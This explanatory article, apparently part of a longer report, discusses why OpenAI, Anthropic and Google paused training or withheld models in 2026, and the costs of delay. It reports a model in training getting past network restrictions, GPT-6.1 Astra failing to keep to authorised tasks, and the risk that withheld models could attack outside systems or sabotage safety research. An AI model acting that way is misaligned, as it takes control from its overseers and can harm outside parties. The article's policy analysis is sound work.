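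Business Today reported that Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, its new leading model, in September 2026. Restricted access is weak evidence of caution by itself, since a company may lack the computing capacity to serve everyone. It can also become a loophole if many partners receive the model before the tests are complete and use it for important work.

### Why developers held models back in 2026

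OpenAI has both paused training and withheld a finished model while its rivals carried on, so competition does not always determine what a company does. The next table gives the most likely triggers for these decisions, inferred from the order of events and the company's explanations.

| What OpenAI did | What came before | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run (announced in August) | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks | An incident, together with a threshold in its own policy |
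| Stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days (September) | A model in training got past network restrictions on 20 September | An incident |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to the tasks it was authorised to do | A test result |
| Admitted four groups of outside evaluators (November) | Altman's promise, the White House accord and California's lawsuit | Public and political pressure |

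Company policy played a part in OpenAI's decision to pause, but incidents seem to have mattered more. In its August statement, OpenAI gave both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons, and said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. The pause gave OpenAI time to secure its research systems and test them against attacks, at what the company called "great cost". It spent some of that time adding protection it could have put in place earlier.

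An incident can also reduce the incentive to hurry. In the two-firm example, hurrying stops being worthwhile once the firm responsible for a failure bears a large enough loss. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI faced investigations, unhappy staff and the prospect of lawsuits, so another failure would probably have harmed it much more than the first. Self-interest could therefore explain the pauses, but alarm among managers could explain them equally well, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives.

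The best example of a test changing a release decision is that of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose rollout OpenAI halted. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes failed.

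OpenAI had a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in use by 17 November, seven weeks after the news that it had shelved the previous model (Willison, 2026). That is about as long as the median lead on Epoch AI's index, so OpenAI may have given up roughly one turn in the lead by shelving the model. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra was a repaired version or a different model, a company that releases often loses less by withholding one model than a company that stakes everything on a single launch.

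Anthropic responded differently in August, arguing that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that had led OpenAI to pause, Axios reports. It later delayed the start of training for new models by six weeks, but neither company stopped developing new models.

By November, the debate inside both companies had moved beyond testing schedules. More than two dozen people familiar with it said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

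These sources are unnamed, and "many" could describe a small share of two large workforces. Both companies said they might go more slowly, OpenAI because of its new safety requirements and Anthropic even if that hurt the company. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, suggested that such worries may be the next best way to slow the industry if governments do not. Politicians also took up the report, and Representative Greg Casar called for Congress to hear from the employees.

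On the same day, Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The timing alone does not show that the report caused the fall. If the report did cause it, investors may have been worried about an unsafe model or about one that the company could never sell, and those worries would push managers in opposite directions.

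### What can go wrong with waiting

A longer test delays a model's benefits as well as its risks. If a new model can find software weaknesses that criminals are already exploiting, testing it for four more weeks leaves those weaknesses open for that much longer. A new model can also be safer than the one it replaces. The delay is easiest to justify when the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse, and when the developer can name the unfinished test that might change its release decision.

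Developers that ignore a rule can take customers from those that follow it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not endorse the call for a joint slowdown. He argued that developers already have a strong reason to correct their models, because customers will not buy a dangerous product. That incentive probably works for failures that customers can see, but it does much less to prevent failures that are rare, hidden or mainly harmful to other people. A rule could reduce the advantage of ignoring it by covering every model sold in a market, wherever the developer is based, as the EU's does. But it could not easily stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights for anyone to download.

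The other danger is that a developer uses an untested model internally without releasing it. This may protect the public from misuse, but the model can still attack outside systems, steal information or damage the company's own safety research. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. A developer could also use the withheld model to build a stronger one while outsiders know little about either. A 20-day rule that covers only the period before public release would allow all of this, so developers need to test for dangerous behaviour before wide internal use and finish the remaining tests before release.
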